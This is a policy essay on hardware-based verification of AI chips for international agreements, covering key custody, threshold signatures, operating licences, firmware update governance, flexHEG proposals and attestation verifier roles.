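In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to obtain the keys. NVIDIA cites it as a warning against backdoors, but it was also an experiment in confidential inspection. Because the cipher was classified, the government invited five outside cryptographers to review it, and they found no significant weakness. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the mechanism for official access, which the panel's report on the cipher had not covered.

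Britain tried a longer-lasting arrangement for Huawei's telecoms equipment. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre that Huawei paid for examined the company's source code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the inspectors could not reliably confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Publishing the code would have left them with the same problem of matching a design to the product.

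Confidential inspection can still cover parts that no maker would publish, and it gives ordinary attackers no help. But it requires every other country to trust the panel, and an expert who finds a flaw may be unable to explain it in public. Software that checks a secret design and releases only a verdict would avoid exposing the design to people, but both sides would first need hardware they trusted to run it.

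Combining publication with confidential inspection looks most workable. Makers would publish the root of trust, its firmware and the location protocol, because faults there would do the most harm and Caliptra shows that competitors can share such a design. Experts from both sides would inspect in confidence how the root-of-trust block connects to the rest of the GPU, and would choose chips from working data centres to take apart.

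Chipmakers can prepare for this before any agreement exists. Inspectors in 2032 could take apart a chip sold in 2027, but they could compare it with its plans only if the maker had kept the exact layout, source code and software versions for that production run. Archiving these files costs almost nothing compared with designing the chip. Makers could also publish a digital fingerprint of each archive when the chip goes on sale, so that a rival could later check that the files had not been changed since then.

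## Who holds the keys

Inspectors who have matched a chip to its published design still need to know who controls its secret keys. A sound chip will run harmful firmware that carries the right signature, and an ordinary server with the right certificate can pass for a chip.

### Evidence, behaviour and permission to run

| Kind of key | Usual holder | What someone who controls it can do |
|---|---|---|
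| Identity keys | The chip holds its device key; the maker holds the *root key* at the top of its certificates | Forge evidence: a copied device key impersonates one chip, and the root key can certify any number of chips that do not exist |
| Firmware-signing key | The maker | Change how chips behave, including what they measure and report |
| Operating-licence key | Nobody yet; a licensing body, if a law creates one | Stop chips by refusing to sign the licences they need to run |

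The firmware-signing key gives its holder the most control over chips already sold. The holder could add or remove a licence check without using the licence key, and could also make chips sign false readings. A verifier would notice the new firmware's fingerprint only if Nvidia had not added it to the approved list.

### From the chip to Nvidia's root

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's GPUs, describes a chain of five certificates that works roughly as follows, from the chip upwards.

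1. The chip signs its attestations with an attestation key.
2. The *attestation certificate* vouches for that key. The chip signs this certificate with its device key, which Nvidia has burned into fuses.
3. The *device identity certificate* vouches for the device key, and Nvidia's provisioning authority signs it.
4. A *provisioner certificate* and a *model certificate* connect that authority to the top of the chain.
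5. The *root certificate* belongs to Nvidia. Nothing stands above it, so a verifier has to decide beforehand whether to trust it.

The verifier gets the two lowest certificates from the chip and the other three from the driver. The data centre's owner controls the driver but cannot insert a false certificate undetected, because the certificate's signature would not trace back to the root that the verifier already knows.

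The owner's government might be able to hide chips by ordering the manufacturer to certify extra keys, without tampering with the driver or extracting a key from a chip. Suppose the United States has to declare all its AI chips to China and wants to hide 1,000 of them. It orders Nvidia to certify 1,000 new keys, loads these onto an ordinary server in a declared data centre and sends 1,000 real chips to a secret site. Chinese inspectors who ping the data centre receive the right number of valid replies, all fast enough.

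Anyone with the root key could also use it to frame a rival. They could certify a new key, load it onto a machine near a Chinese military base, answer a challenge from there and present the reply as proof of a hidden chip. China would struggle to show that the chip had never existed.

China has reason to worry even if it believes Nvidia would not do this voluntarily, because an American court order or a secret request could compel the company. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

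Nvidia could reduce the suspicion by publishing a dated fingerprint of every device certificate it issues, much as the companies that certify websites record their certificates in public logs. It could not then create a certificate in 2032 for a nonexistent chip and pass it off as one issued in 2027. But it could still list nonexistent chips from the start, so somebody would also have to count the chips leaving the factory.

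*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a check that needs no key from the maker. A customer who rents a GPU runs a program that times memory access across the chip, and the pattern shows what class of chip it is. Nvidia's B200, for example, joins two pieces of silicon, and crossing between them adds 15.5 nanoseconds. The program also uses delays to public landmarks to estimate roughly where the chip is. The check could help expose a server posing as 1,000 AI chips. However, the owner controls the machine and could presumably feed the program invented timings, so a rival could use the result only as supporting evidence.

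### Adding a second endorsement

A chip can rely on more than one root. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is an industry standard for the messages a device uses to prove its identity and which firmware it runs. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* allows up to eight certificate slots, numbered 0 to 7, and each can hold a certificate chain leading to a different root. The maker should fill slot 0 in a trusted place such as the factory. Other parties can fill slots 1 to 7 after the sale, over a protected connection.

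A Chinese inspectorate or an international body could therefore endorse an American chip. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, has drafted a procedure for second endorsements. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* applies that procedure to Caliptra, the open root of trust.

1. The endorser challenges the chip and checks the maker's certificate in slot 0.
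2. The chip sends one of its public keys in a request for a certificate. It signs the request, together with a fresh random number, using a key that the endorser can already check. This shows which chip the request came from.
3. The endorser signs a certificate for the public key, using its own root.
4. It writes the certificate into a free slot, with permission from whoever controls that slot.
5. Verifiers can later ask for evidence from that slot and check it against the endorser's root.

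A second endorsement faces several practical obstacles. DMTF makes the command for writing certificates optional, so a chip can meet the standard without accepting one. The Open Compute Project's draft is unfinished, and an Nvidia engineer's contribution to it does not commit Nvidia to supporting it. Caliptra reserves slot 2 for the chip's owner and slot 3 for a tenant who rents the chip. It reserves no slot for a rival state, though slot 1 is free.

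The endorser could also keep the certificate on its own server, or replace certificates with a list of the public keys it has inspected. Such a list would work for any chip that can attest. An owner would then gain nothing by erasing a certificate from a slot.

The more serious limitation is that the endorser usually relies on the maker's root when it issues its certificate. The Open Compute Project describes this as trust at one point in time. If China endorsed a chip in 2028 and someone stole Nvidia's root key in 2030, the endorsement would still be valid. But if Nvidia had kept a copy of the device key in 2027, China would have endorsed a key that somebody else could use.

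Caliptra offers a partial remedy. It can derive a second key from the factory secret and a random value burned into the chip's fuses after delivery. A maker who had copied only the factory secret could not calculate this key. If the parties were rivals, the inspectors would have to burn in the value with their own equipment, because an owner who saw it could pass it to the maker. The inspectors would also need to know that the chip's firmware could not leak the value.

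Makers therefore decide much of this before the chip leaves the factory.

| Feature | Can anyone add or change it after the sale? |
|---|---|
| Device key | No, though a derived key is possible if the maker left fuses for it |
| Maker's certificate in slot 0 | No in Caliptra, where the slot is read-only |
| Another party's certificate | Yes, if the firmware accepts it |
| A rival's own list of public keys | Yes |
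| Public key with which the chip checks firmware | Usually not, unless the maker left a spare |
| Licence check | Yes, by new firmware, if the chip has secure boot and a clock that the owner cannot reset |

A chip mandate could require makers to support the optional command and leave one slot for a future inspector. The cost should be small for a chip that already uses SPDM.

### Four possible custodians

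Device keys should stay inside their chips, so custody concerns the root, firmware-signing and licence keys.

| Custodian | Advantage | Danger between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | It already runs the system and can repair faults quickly | Its government can compel it |
| One government | It can enforce its export law directly | Other states' chips depend on its goodwill |
| Owner | It keeps control of its equipment | It may be the party that is cheating |
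| Quorum of states | No single state can act alone | Members may collude, or fail to agree |

Owner custody works well inside a company. A cloud provider can endorse chips from several makers under one root, which simplifies its own security checks. Owner custody is much weaker between rivals, because an owner with the firmware-signing key could install firmware that reported whatever the owner wanted.

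Identity evidence may not need a quorum, because two endorsements can exist side by side. China can check a chip against its own root while the United States uses Nvidia's. Firmware is different, since both sides have to accept the same code on the same chip.

### How a quorum signs

A *threshold signature* requires at least k of n parties to take part. Each party uses its share of the key to compute part of the signature. Anyone can then combine k of these parts into a complete signature, without the whole key ever existing in one place.

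In a 2-of-3 scheme, the secret could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party's share could be a point on that line. For the line y = 5 + 3x, the secret is 5, and the three parties receive the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two parties could work out the line and therefore the secret, but one party could not, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A 3-of-3 scheme uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that too few shares reveal nothing about the secret. The parties also combine their partial signatures without ever calculating the secret.

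A chip can check a quorum's joint signature like any ordinary signature, so it needs only one public key and no new circuit. But the parties have to create the key jointly before the maker installs its public half. If Nvidia divided its present firmware-signing key into shares, it could not prove that it had destroyed the original. For chips already sold, a quorum would be convincing only if the maker had left room for a new public key.

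Aarne and Petrie describe an alternative in which each state holds its own key and the chip counts the signatures. Everyone can then see who approved an action, but designers have to build the counting into the chip or its boot code.

### Two of three or all three

Suppose the United States, China and a neutral body each hold one share of the firmware-signing key. The last row of the table assumes that each share has an independent 1% chance of loss per year and that nobody replaces lost shares.

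| | 2-of-3 | 3-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Can one rival and the neutral body overrule the other rival? | Yes | No |
| Can the two rivals act without the neutral body? | Yes | No |
| Can one party block an action alone? | No | Yes |
| What happens if one party loses its share? | The other two can still sign, but only together | Nobody can sign |
| How many shares must a thief copy? | Two | Three |
| Chance of losing the ability to sign within ten years | 2.6% | 26% |

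Under a 2-of-3 rule, the neutral body decides whenever the rivals disagree. Both rivals would have strong reasons to bribe its staff, spy on it or fight over its appointments. If it sided with the United States, the two could install firmware on chips in Chinese data centres over China's objections. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a coalition could slow down a type of chip or AI model that mainly one state uses, and they expect major states to insist on a veto.

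A 3-of-3 rule gives each party a veto over signing, but one fire or careless official could leave the parties unable to sign at all. A state trying to obstruct the others could also claim to have lost its share. Sealed backups would make loss much less likely, but each one is another thing a spy could copy. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the two remaining parties could replace the lost share together.

For firmware, 3-of-3 with backups still looks like the better choice. If the parties cannot agree, the chips keep running the old version, which is usually tolerable unless that version has a dangerous fault or an expiry date. Using 3-of-3 for operating licences would be far riskier, because any one party could stop every chip by refusing to sign. If k of n parties must sign a licence, any n − k + 1 of them can block it.

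### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, the American government's 1993 encryption chip, also used divided keys. The National Security Agency had designed it for telephone calls. The government split each chip's unique secret key in two, giving one half to the standards agency NIST and the other to a branch of the Treasury. Investigators needed both halves to listen to a call, but both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so from a foreign customer's perspective the American government held the whole key.

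Before a call, the sending chip transmitted an access field containing the key for that call, encrypted so that officials could recover it with the two halves of the chip's own key. The receiving chip would not work unless the field passed a check. Matt Blaze showed that the check was short enough for a user to find, by trial and error, a meaningless field that passed, which left officials unable to recover the key.

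The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary federal standard and tried to create a market for it through its own purchases and easier export approval. Civil liberties groups and cryptographers opposed it. Computer companies argued that foreign customers would not buy equipment whose keys the American government held. Those customers could get encryption without such a feature elsewhere, some of it as free software. AT&T built the chip into a telephone security device, but few others wanted it. By 1996 the government had given up on Clipper and was promoting other ways to give officials access to keys. It relaxed most export controls on encryption around 2000.

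Opponents of chip mandates can fairly cite the commercial lesson, but Clipper differs from a location check in three important ways.

- Clipper required the government to hold copies of secret keys. A location check needs only the public key, and it works best if nobody outside the chip has the secret one.
- Clipper gave officials access to private conversations, whereas a delay check reveals roughly how far away a chip is.
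- Clipper's users could switch to free software that did the same job. Someone who wants Nvidia's best chips has fewer alternatives, although Huawei's are improving.

The comparison would be fair if a chipmaker kept copies of its device keys and a government could demand them. It also fits operating licences better than location checks, because a licence system depends on a key that outsiders hold.

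### Foster's operating licences

Representative Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make advanced processors verify a licence before operating, according to Infobae. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Foster wanted regulators to require both location tracking and a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced later the same month, did not require licensing, which would be harder to build than location tracking.

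Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, outlined how chip licensing might work. A licensing body would sign a licence valid for, say, six months. Each time the chip was switched on, it would check the signature and compare the expiry date with a trusted clock, and it would start only if the licence was valid. The chip would not need an internet connection between renewals.

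The chip's owner must not be able to bypass secure boot, or he could load firmware that lacks the licence check. Foster said that Nvidia's public documents seem to refer to a debug mode that bypasses secure boot, and that exported chips could not be allowed to have one.

Foster argues for licences because detecting a theft does not stop the stolen chips from working. He described a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia inspected and found in order, then found empty a week or two later. A location check might have detected the theft, but the chips would have gone on working in China. If the chips had needed licences, the authorities could have refused to renew them. Foster also wants to use renewal to enforce reporting rules, because an owner who stopped filing reports would have to explain why before getting the next licence.

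The lock would take time to disable stolen chips. Chips stolen at a random point in a six-month licence would keep working for three months on average. Chips that check their licence only at start-up could run even longer, until someone restarts them. Monthly licences would cut the average to about two weeks, but an outage at the licensing body would then shut down honest customers' chips sooner.

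The main objection is that whoever issues licences gains power over other countries' computers. A government could refuse to renew licences over a trade dispute, or threaten to do so in a crisis, when hospitals and banks might depend on the chips. Foster accepts much of this objection. He said other free countries would not tolerate President Trump alone deciding who may run their GPUs, and that European and Asian scientists' mistrust of the American government had surprised him.

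He suggests dividing the licence key among six countries that control essential parts of the chip supply chain, so that any four could issue a licence. The system would still work if two shares were lost, including Taiwan's if China invaded. No country could shut down chips alone, but any three could by refusing to sign. Foster spoke of splitting and reassembling the key, but a threshold signature would be safer, since whoever reassembles a key can copy it.

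This might reassure Germany or Japan, but it would not reassure China, because Foster wants the six to be democracies that keep advanced chips from China. Giving China a seventh share would not help much if the other six could still outvote it.

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states issue a valid licence, so that a chip stops only if all of them refuse. Neither Washington nor Beijing could then disable the other's data centres. But Beijing could also license every smuggled chip, which would defeat Foster's purpose. Any operating licence that assures China that nobody can stop its chips will also let it run smuggled ones.

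Licences could still make missing chips less of a problem for mutual verification. If a state reported that 500 chips had gone missing, its rival might suspect that they were in a secret data centre. Under a joint arrangement, both sides could refuse to license those 500. Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. A state that caught its rival cheating could respond at once, without first unlocking its own chips.

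If Congress takes up licences, it could require makers to keep the licence check separate from the location check, with different keys and firmware modules. A later agreement could then adopt the location check without the licence check.

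## Firmware updates as a way to extend the mechanism and as a threat

Separating the location check from a licence check will help a later agreement only if firmware updates keep them separate. A chip sold under a first mandate will probably run many firmware versions, and inspectors who have approved one version know very little about the next.

### From source code to a new measurement

Suppose Nvidia finds that version 7 of its firmware sometimes lets ordinary software read the device key, and writes version 8 to fix the flaw. A secure update would work roughly as follows.

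1. Engineers change the source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the file of instructions that the chip will run.
2. Nvidia computes the file's fingerprint and signs it with the firmware-signing key.
3. Nvidia publishes the signed file. The owner downloads it, or carries it in on a disk if the data centre has no internet connection.
4. The chip's root of trust checks the signature and rejects the file if anyone has altered it since Nvidia signed it.
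5. The root of trust also compares the version number with a minimum held in protected memory. Once version 8 works, the chip raises the minimum to 8, so nobody can bring back version 7 and its fault.
6. The chip restarts. Until then it goes on running version 7.
7. At start-up the root of trust takes a fingerprint of version 8, which appears in the next attestation.

| Step | Who could add something | Who could refuse | Who could detect it |
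|---|---|---|---|
| Build | An engineer, or an intruder on the build machine | The maker's reviewers | Anyone able to rebuild the file from published code |
| Signature | The key holder, by signing a second, secret file | Every party whose signature the chip requires | Other parties, if chips accept only files in a public log |
| Delivery | The maker, by sending one customer a different signed file | The owner or its government | Customers who compare fingerprints |
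| Signature and version checks | Someone who defeats secure boot with physical access | The chip | An inspector who finds signs of tampering |
| Restart | Nobody | The owner, by leaving the chip running | A verifier that still receives the old fingerprint |
| New measurement | Nobody, if the root of trust is sound | The verifier, by rejecting the fingerprint | The verifier |

The verifier will notice version 8, because changing a single character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. But the verifier can't tell from the fingerprint what the change does.

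### Repair, extension and sabotage

A firmware update is by far the cheapest way to give installed chips a new function. If an agreement in 2031 required signed usage counts, an update could add them to any chips whose hardware could support them. Replacing the world's frontier chips instead would cost about $600 billion at the H100's price.

A firmware update can also invalidate an earlier inspection. Suppose China approves firmware version 8 in 2029 for American chips in its own data centres. A year later, Nvidia signs version 9 under a secret government order, and the new version hides fragments of customers' data in its reports or slows the chips down in a crisis. China can protect itself by refusing to install version 9.

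For chips in American data centres, China faces a different danger. Version 9 of the firmware might make them report only half the work they do, and the owner would willingly install it. China cannot refuse the update. It can only reject the new firmware's fingerprint and stop relying on the chips' reports until someone explains the change.

An update that combines a repair with an unwelcome function would cause the worst disputes. China would have to accept the function or keep the flaw, and the United States could reasonably say it no longer trusted reports from version 8. Chipmakers can mostly avoid this by shipping repairs and new functions as separate files with separate fingerprints.

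### Four rules for approving an update

| Rule | Emergency repair | Later extension | Protection against abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | Impossible | Impossible | Strong against later changes, none against a fault in the original |
| Maker alone decides | Fastest | Easy, if the maker or its government wants it | Weakest |
| Owner may refuse | Fast for willing owners | Only with the owner's consent | Protects the owner, but not a rival checking the owner |
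| Quorum must approve | Slow | Possible if enough approvers agree | Strong, unless approvers collude |

Only the maker can sign firmware updates for today's data-centre chips, and the owner decides when to install them. To force owners to update, Petrie and Aarne suggest an operating licence that names a minimum firmware version. The chip would stop if its firmware was older. An owner with a three-month licence could still ignore an update for up to three months.

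*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how a quorum might run such a system. Every approver has to sign each new version, and each version expires after, say, three months. If a version expired before the approvers agreed on a successor, every chip would lock, so a smaller number of approvers may extend the old version.

Extensions create an opportunity to cheat. After all the approvers sign a stricter version, a few might secretly extend the old one and keep using it in a hidden data centre. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie would have chips attest to which version they run, but this does not help with chips that a state claims to have lost. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make cheating harder, but it would also let a few approvers withhold their signatures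 to win concessions. Each approver could also keep their key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, though nobody has yet worked out the details.

If updates are voluntary, a state could delay installing a stricter version until its rival had installed it, and until then only the state that delayed could break the new rule. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless consider voluntary updates sufficient when chips only provide evidence, because an attestation shows which version each chip runs. An agreement could set a date by which both sides' chips had to report the new version's fingerprint.

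For mutual verification, the best rule is probably to require a quorum to approve each firmware update and to let the chips' owner refuse it. No state could then change the chips' reports alone, and nobody could use an expiry date to shut down another state's chips. This rule would be slow in an emergency, since three governments might need weeks to review a repair that Nvidia could ship in a day. Verifiers can limit the harm without changing the chips by refusing to accept the fingerprint of the flawed firmware, version 7. Inspectors would then have to do the checking until the chips ran the repaired version 8.

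Approvers could also agree on a lower threshold for small changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority to update the whole system and fewer signatures to adjust a setting within an agreed range.

### Tying a measurement to reviewed code

An approver that signs version 8 needs to know that the file matches the source code its experts have read. Compilers often insert details such as the date or a folder name, so two builds of the same code can differ. In a *reproducible build*, engineers remove these details and keep the compiler version and settings constant, so anyone who repeats the build gets the same file, apart from the maker's signature. Outsiders can already rebuild the Tor Browser, a privacy tool, in this way.

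A *public update log* lists every firmware version the maker has released, with its fingerprint and source code. The operator can add entries but cannot change old ones unnoticed. The log combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint represents the whole list. Any change to an old entry would change that final fingerprint. Proving that version 8 is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, so the maker can send the proof with the update.

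With both tools, an outsider could trace a chip's report back to readable code.

1. Find the fingerprint from the attestation in the log.
2. Download the source code and build instructions for that entry.
3. Build the file and check that its fingerprint matches.
4. Read the code, or rely on experts who have.

The log is most useful against a special firmware version made for one customer. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature proves an approver signed an update, but proving that it did not sign one would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key. If verifiers reject any version missing from the log, a secretly signed version would be little use for faking evidence, though it could still be used to spy on an owner who installed it. The log's operator might also show the United States one list and China another, so both should keep copies and regularly compare their final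 fingerprints.

Neither tool proves anything about the hardware. With a decoy root of trust or a stolen device key, a cheater could report version 8's fingerprint while the chip ran something else, so inspectors would still have to take sample chips apart. Matching code may also be unsafe, since reviewers can miss a flaw and a corrupted compiler could put the same backdoor into everyone's build.

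Even while Nvidia keeps its firmware closed, it could publish a log of fingerprints alone, which would expose special versions without revealing any code.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

The most detailed proposal for updatable verification is Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEG. ARIA, the British government's research agency, commissioned three reports on it, published in April 2025. The overview report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, credits the original idea to David Dalrymple, one of its authors.

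The *guarantee processor* is a small general-purpose processor placed between the AI chip and everything the chip connects to. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, check them against a set of rules, and encrypt what leaves. It can also sign a short statement, for example that a company trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or the model. Guarantee processors on different chips would exchange signed records so that they could check work spread across a data centre.

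A key-erasing *secure enclosure* surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. In some versions, it also destroys the chip when its sensors detect an intrusion. Under the proposal, this trigger would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

The guarantee processor's design would be public, which is easier for a maker to accept than publishing the design of a whole GPU. States that still distrusted the processor could each supply their own. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two such processors that locks if their outputs differ. This blocks a backdoor in either one, but it also lets either supplier stop the chip by making its processor give wrong answers. They also mention a version with three processors and a majority vote, which would reduce that risk.

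Because the processor is general-purpose, an update can give it new rules, and several kinds of party could control them.

| Who sets the rules | What the device would do |
|---|---|
| The owner | Sign the statements that the owner chooses to make |
| The owner, under a binding commitment | Apply a rule that the owner cannot cancel for a fixed period |
| One government | Enforce that government's conditions, such as a licence |
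| A quorum of states | Enforce rules that the states have approved together |

In the conference talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) set out the requirements a device must meet to be called a flexHEG. No authority may be able to use it for covert surveillance, "regardless of any future updates to its firmware". Its core functions, and any optional ones such as location checks, must work without a network connection or through a *data diode*, a link that lets data in but not out. Governments could block certain computations, but only under published policies. He also wants policies that can change as often as every ten minutes, and a quorum that can vote to change its own membership.

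Allowing fast updates while permanently ruling out surveillance is hard, because a permanent layer beneath the firmware would have to recognise and reject every harmful update. Its designers would need an exact definition of surveillance and would have to write the permanent code without mistakes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* judges this "most likely not feasible" in early devices and suggests using those devices for verification without forced updates, so that an owner who disliked a new version could keep the old one.

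A data diode offers a physical guarantee instead, because no firmware can send data out through a link that only carries data in. Evidence still has to leave, perhaps as a short signed report that the owner reads and carries out on a disk. Firmware could hide stolen data in the report's signature, using the random numbers that many signature methods rely on. Designers can prevent this with a method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

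A delay check cannot run through a data diode, because the landmark has to receive a quick reply. Dalrymple proposes that satellites broadcast signed signals to the device. The signature would show that a signal was genuine, but an owner could presumably relay it from elsewhere, so the device would need a very accurate clock to detect the relay. Rival states might find it simpler to let inspectors bring a landmark into the data centre and connect it to an isolated local network.

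### Passing control to a quorum

Dalrymple also wants one government, or a few, to be able to start the system and later share control without making new chips. This could be the most important part of the proposal for a first mandate.

In the procedure that Petrie and Aarne describe, the chip stores a list of authorised signers and accepts an update only when the required number of different signers on the list have signed it. In 2028 the list might contain only Nvidia, with one signature required. In 2032 Nvidia could sign an update that replaces the list with the United States, China and a neutral body, and requires all three to sign later updates.

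China would need to know which layer of the chip holds the list. If the permanent boot code still accepts anything Nvidia has signed, Nvidia could later sign firmware that ignores the list. China would see an unfamiliar fingerprint and could stop trusting the chip's reports, but it could not prevent the change. Preventing it requires boot code that checks the list, and engineers can build in that check only before the chip is made.

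### What exists so far

In August 2024, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* predicted that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. At least one partial prototype existed by April 2025. Petrie and Aarne say it takes detailed measurements of power use.

A year later Ansari reviewed the designs for metering computation on the chip, including flexHEG, and classed them as plausible but without working prototypes, which is level 2 or 3 on a nine-level technology readiness scale. The memo had aimed for at least level 7. Ansari relied on public documents up to April 2026, so private or later projects could be further along.

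Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the main parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years of work, not counting the work of combining and installing them. They suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million, which is modest for the chip industry. They also wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

The enclosure may be the hardest part. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through while keeping out an attacker's probes. Petrie and Aarne knew of four devices on sale with the highest American certification for physical security, all of them cryptographic processors. They think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

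### Objections and replies

Ansari objects that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published the performance cost of sending all of a chip's data through it. Petrie and Aarne offer a partial estimate. Encrypting a byte takes about 75 operations, the links between an H100 and its neighbours carry 900 billion bytes a second, and the chip can perform 1.98 quadrillion simple operations a second:

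900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

Encrypting traffic to the chip's own memory would take about 11%, and encrypting traffic to the wider network only about 0.5%. These figures favour placing the guarantee processor at the network connection. But they cover only encryption, not checking what the chip is doing, so Ansari's objection will stand until someone builds the device and measures it.

Ansari also thinks designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that prevents it. Petrie and Aarne agree when the chip is used only for verification. Preventing tampering becomes necessary when the chip has to enforce rules against an owner who no longer cares about being caught, which is another reason to start with chips that only provide evidence.

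Another objection is that even perfect devices cover only the chips that carry them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects older chips to run for years with few guarantees or none. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as dangerous AI work comes to need less hardware, finding hidden chips will be the first task to fail. They say satellites reliably spot data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. FlexHEG's proposers accept that it would govern only the largest projects. They rely on factory monitoring, inspections and intelligence work for the rest, so states should not divert money from these measures to flexHEG.

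Mathematical proofs are a possible alternative to the new hardware, since they can in principle let a company prove facts about a calculation without revealing it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says such proofs are still "egregiously expensive" for AI.

The proposers warn that whoever controls the rules could abuse them to gain power over much of the world's computing. They argue that a device that only verifies cannot stop anyone's work, and that rules should require the consent of several major states. This is persuasive for verification, but with enforced rules, a small country would depend on how the major states voted, even if it shared an approver's seat with other countries, an arrangement Aarne and Petrie suggest.

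They also consider a fallback set of rules that would always permit small-scale computing and that no update could remove. But any security flaw in the fallback would be just as permanent, unless owners agreed to install a repair.

### What a first mandate should say about updates

A chip mandate can keep this route open without adopting flexHEG.

| Provision | When it has to be in place |
|---|---|
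| A protected version counter, and space for other approvers' keys that the boot code will consult | Before manufacture |
| Verification code in its own file, with its own fingerprint | Preferably in the first version, because separating it later means rewriting and reviewing it again |
| A public log of every released version, with the maker archiving the source code and build tools | From the first shipment |
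| Updates and attestations that can travel by disk or local network | Before the first air-gapped site has to comply |
| Advance notice of new functions, with an exception for urgent repairs | Before the first new function |
| The owner's right to refuse an update, with no expiry date that stops the chip | Before owners install firmware that can expire |

Only the counter and the key space need hardware changes. The first rule is unlikely to require those, so chipmakers would probably have to make them voluntarily. Commerce could ask for the other provisions in its final rule in 2027.

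Officials may worry that a right to refuse updates would let smugglers keep firmware with a known flaw. Commerce could treat chips with outdated firmware as unverified and weigh that when their owner applies to buy more. Honest owners would then have a reason to update, and Washington would not need the power to switch off chips it had already approved for export.

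## One national verifier or several parties checking the same evidence

Before Commerce can treat a chip as unverified, someone has to evaluate the chip's evidence. In Fleet Intelligence, a server run by Nvidia does this and returns a pass or a fail. An American agency can question Nvidia if a result looks odd. China would receive the same result from a company under American law and would have no way to check it.

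### Who does what in an attestation

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a common vocabulary for attestation, including the roles below. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, but it is not itself a formal standard and leaves message formats to others.

| Role | Task | Who fills it for an Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|
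| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device can produce honest evidence | Nvidia, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | Nvidia, through its manifest service |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a result | The Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), or software that a customer runs |
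| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for judging | Nvidia, for NRAS |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The customer or, under a mandate, perhaps Commerce |

When a customer uses NRAS, Nvidia fills four of the six roles. A *reference manifest* is a signed list of the measurements a chip should report if it is running approved software. Nvidia creates one whenever it builds a new driver or a new VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.

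According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI on protected hardware, the verifier checks the certificates and signatures and also uses Nvidia's status service to check whether Nvidia has cancelled any of the certificates. It then reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the evidence, fetches the matching manifests and checks Nvidia's signatures on them before comparing the measurements against them, a procedure that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also describes. When NRAS is the verifier, it signs a file containing its verdict.

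### Checking without Nvidia's server

A rival could do most of this itself, because NVIDIA has published its verification software under an open-source licence. Suppose Chinese inspectors want to check an American company's chips in Johor, Malaysia. They send the operator a random number. The operator uses that number to collect evidence from the chips, saves the evidence to a file and sends it to Beijing. According to NVIDIA's *Command Reference*, the software can check saved evidence as long as the checker supplies the original number.

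The inspectors also need the manifests. In April 2025, an IETF wiki page showed how to download them from Nvidia's public service without a password or key. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* describes a download that uses a key from an Nvidia developer account. Access could therefore become harder, so inspectors would benefit from keeping copies. The software can read manifests from a local folder, according to Nvidia's *Configuration Guide*.

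Certificate status is harder to check independently. Nvidia's *Integration Options* advertises "zero network dependencies after setup" for local verification, but its *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows the local verifier contacting Nvidia's manifest and status services. Each status query names the certificate being checked, according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, so Nvidia could learn which chips Chinese inspectors were examining. Nvidia also offers Trust Outpost, which stores manifests and status information on the customer's own premises, but access requires an agreement with the company, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*. A signed public list of all cancelled certificates would suit rivals better, because inspectors could download the whole list without revealing which chip they were checking.

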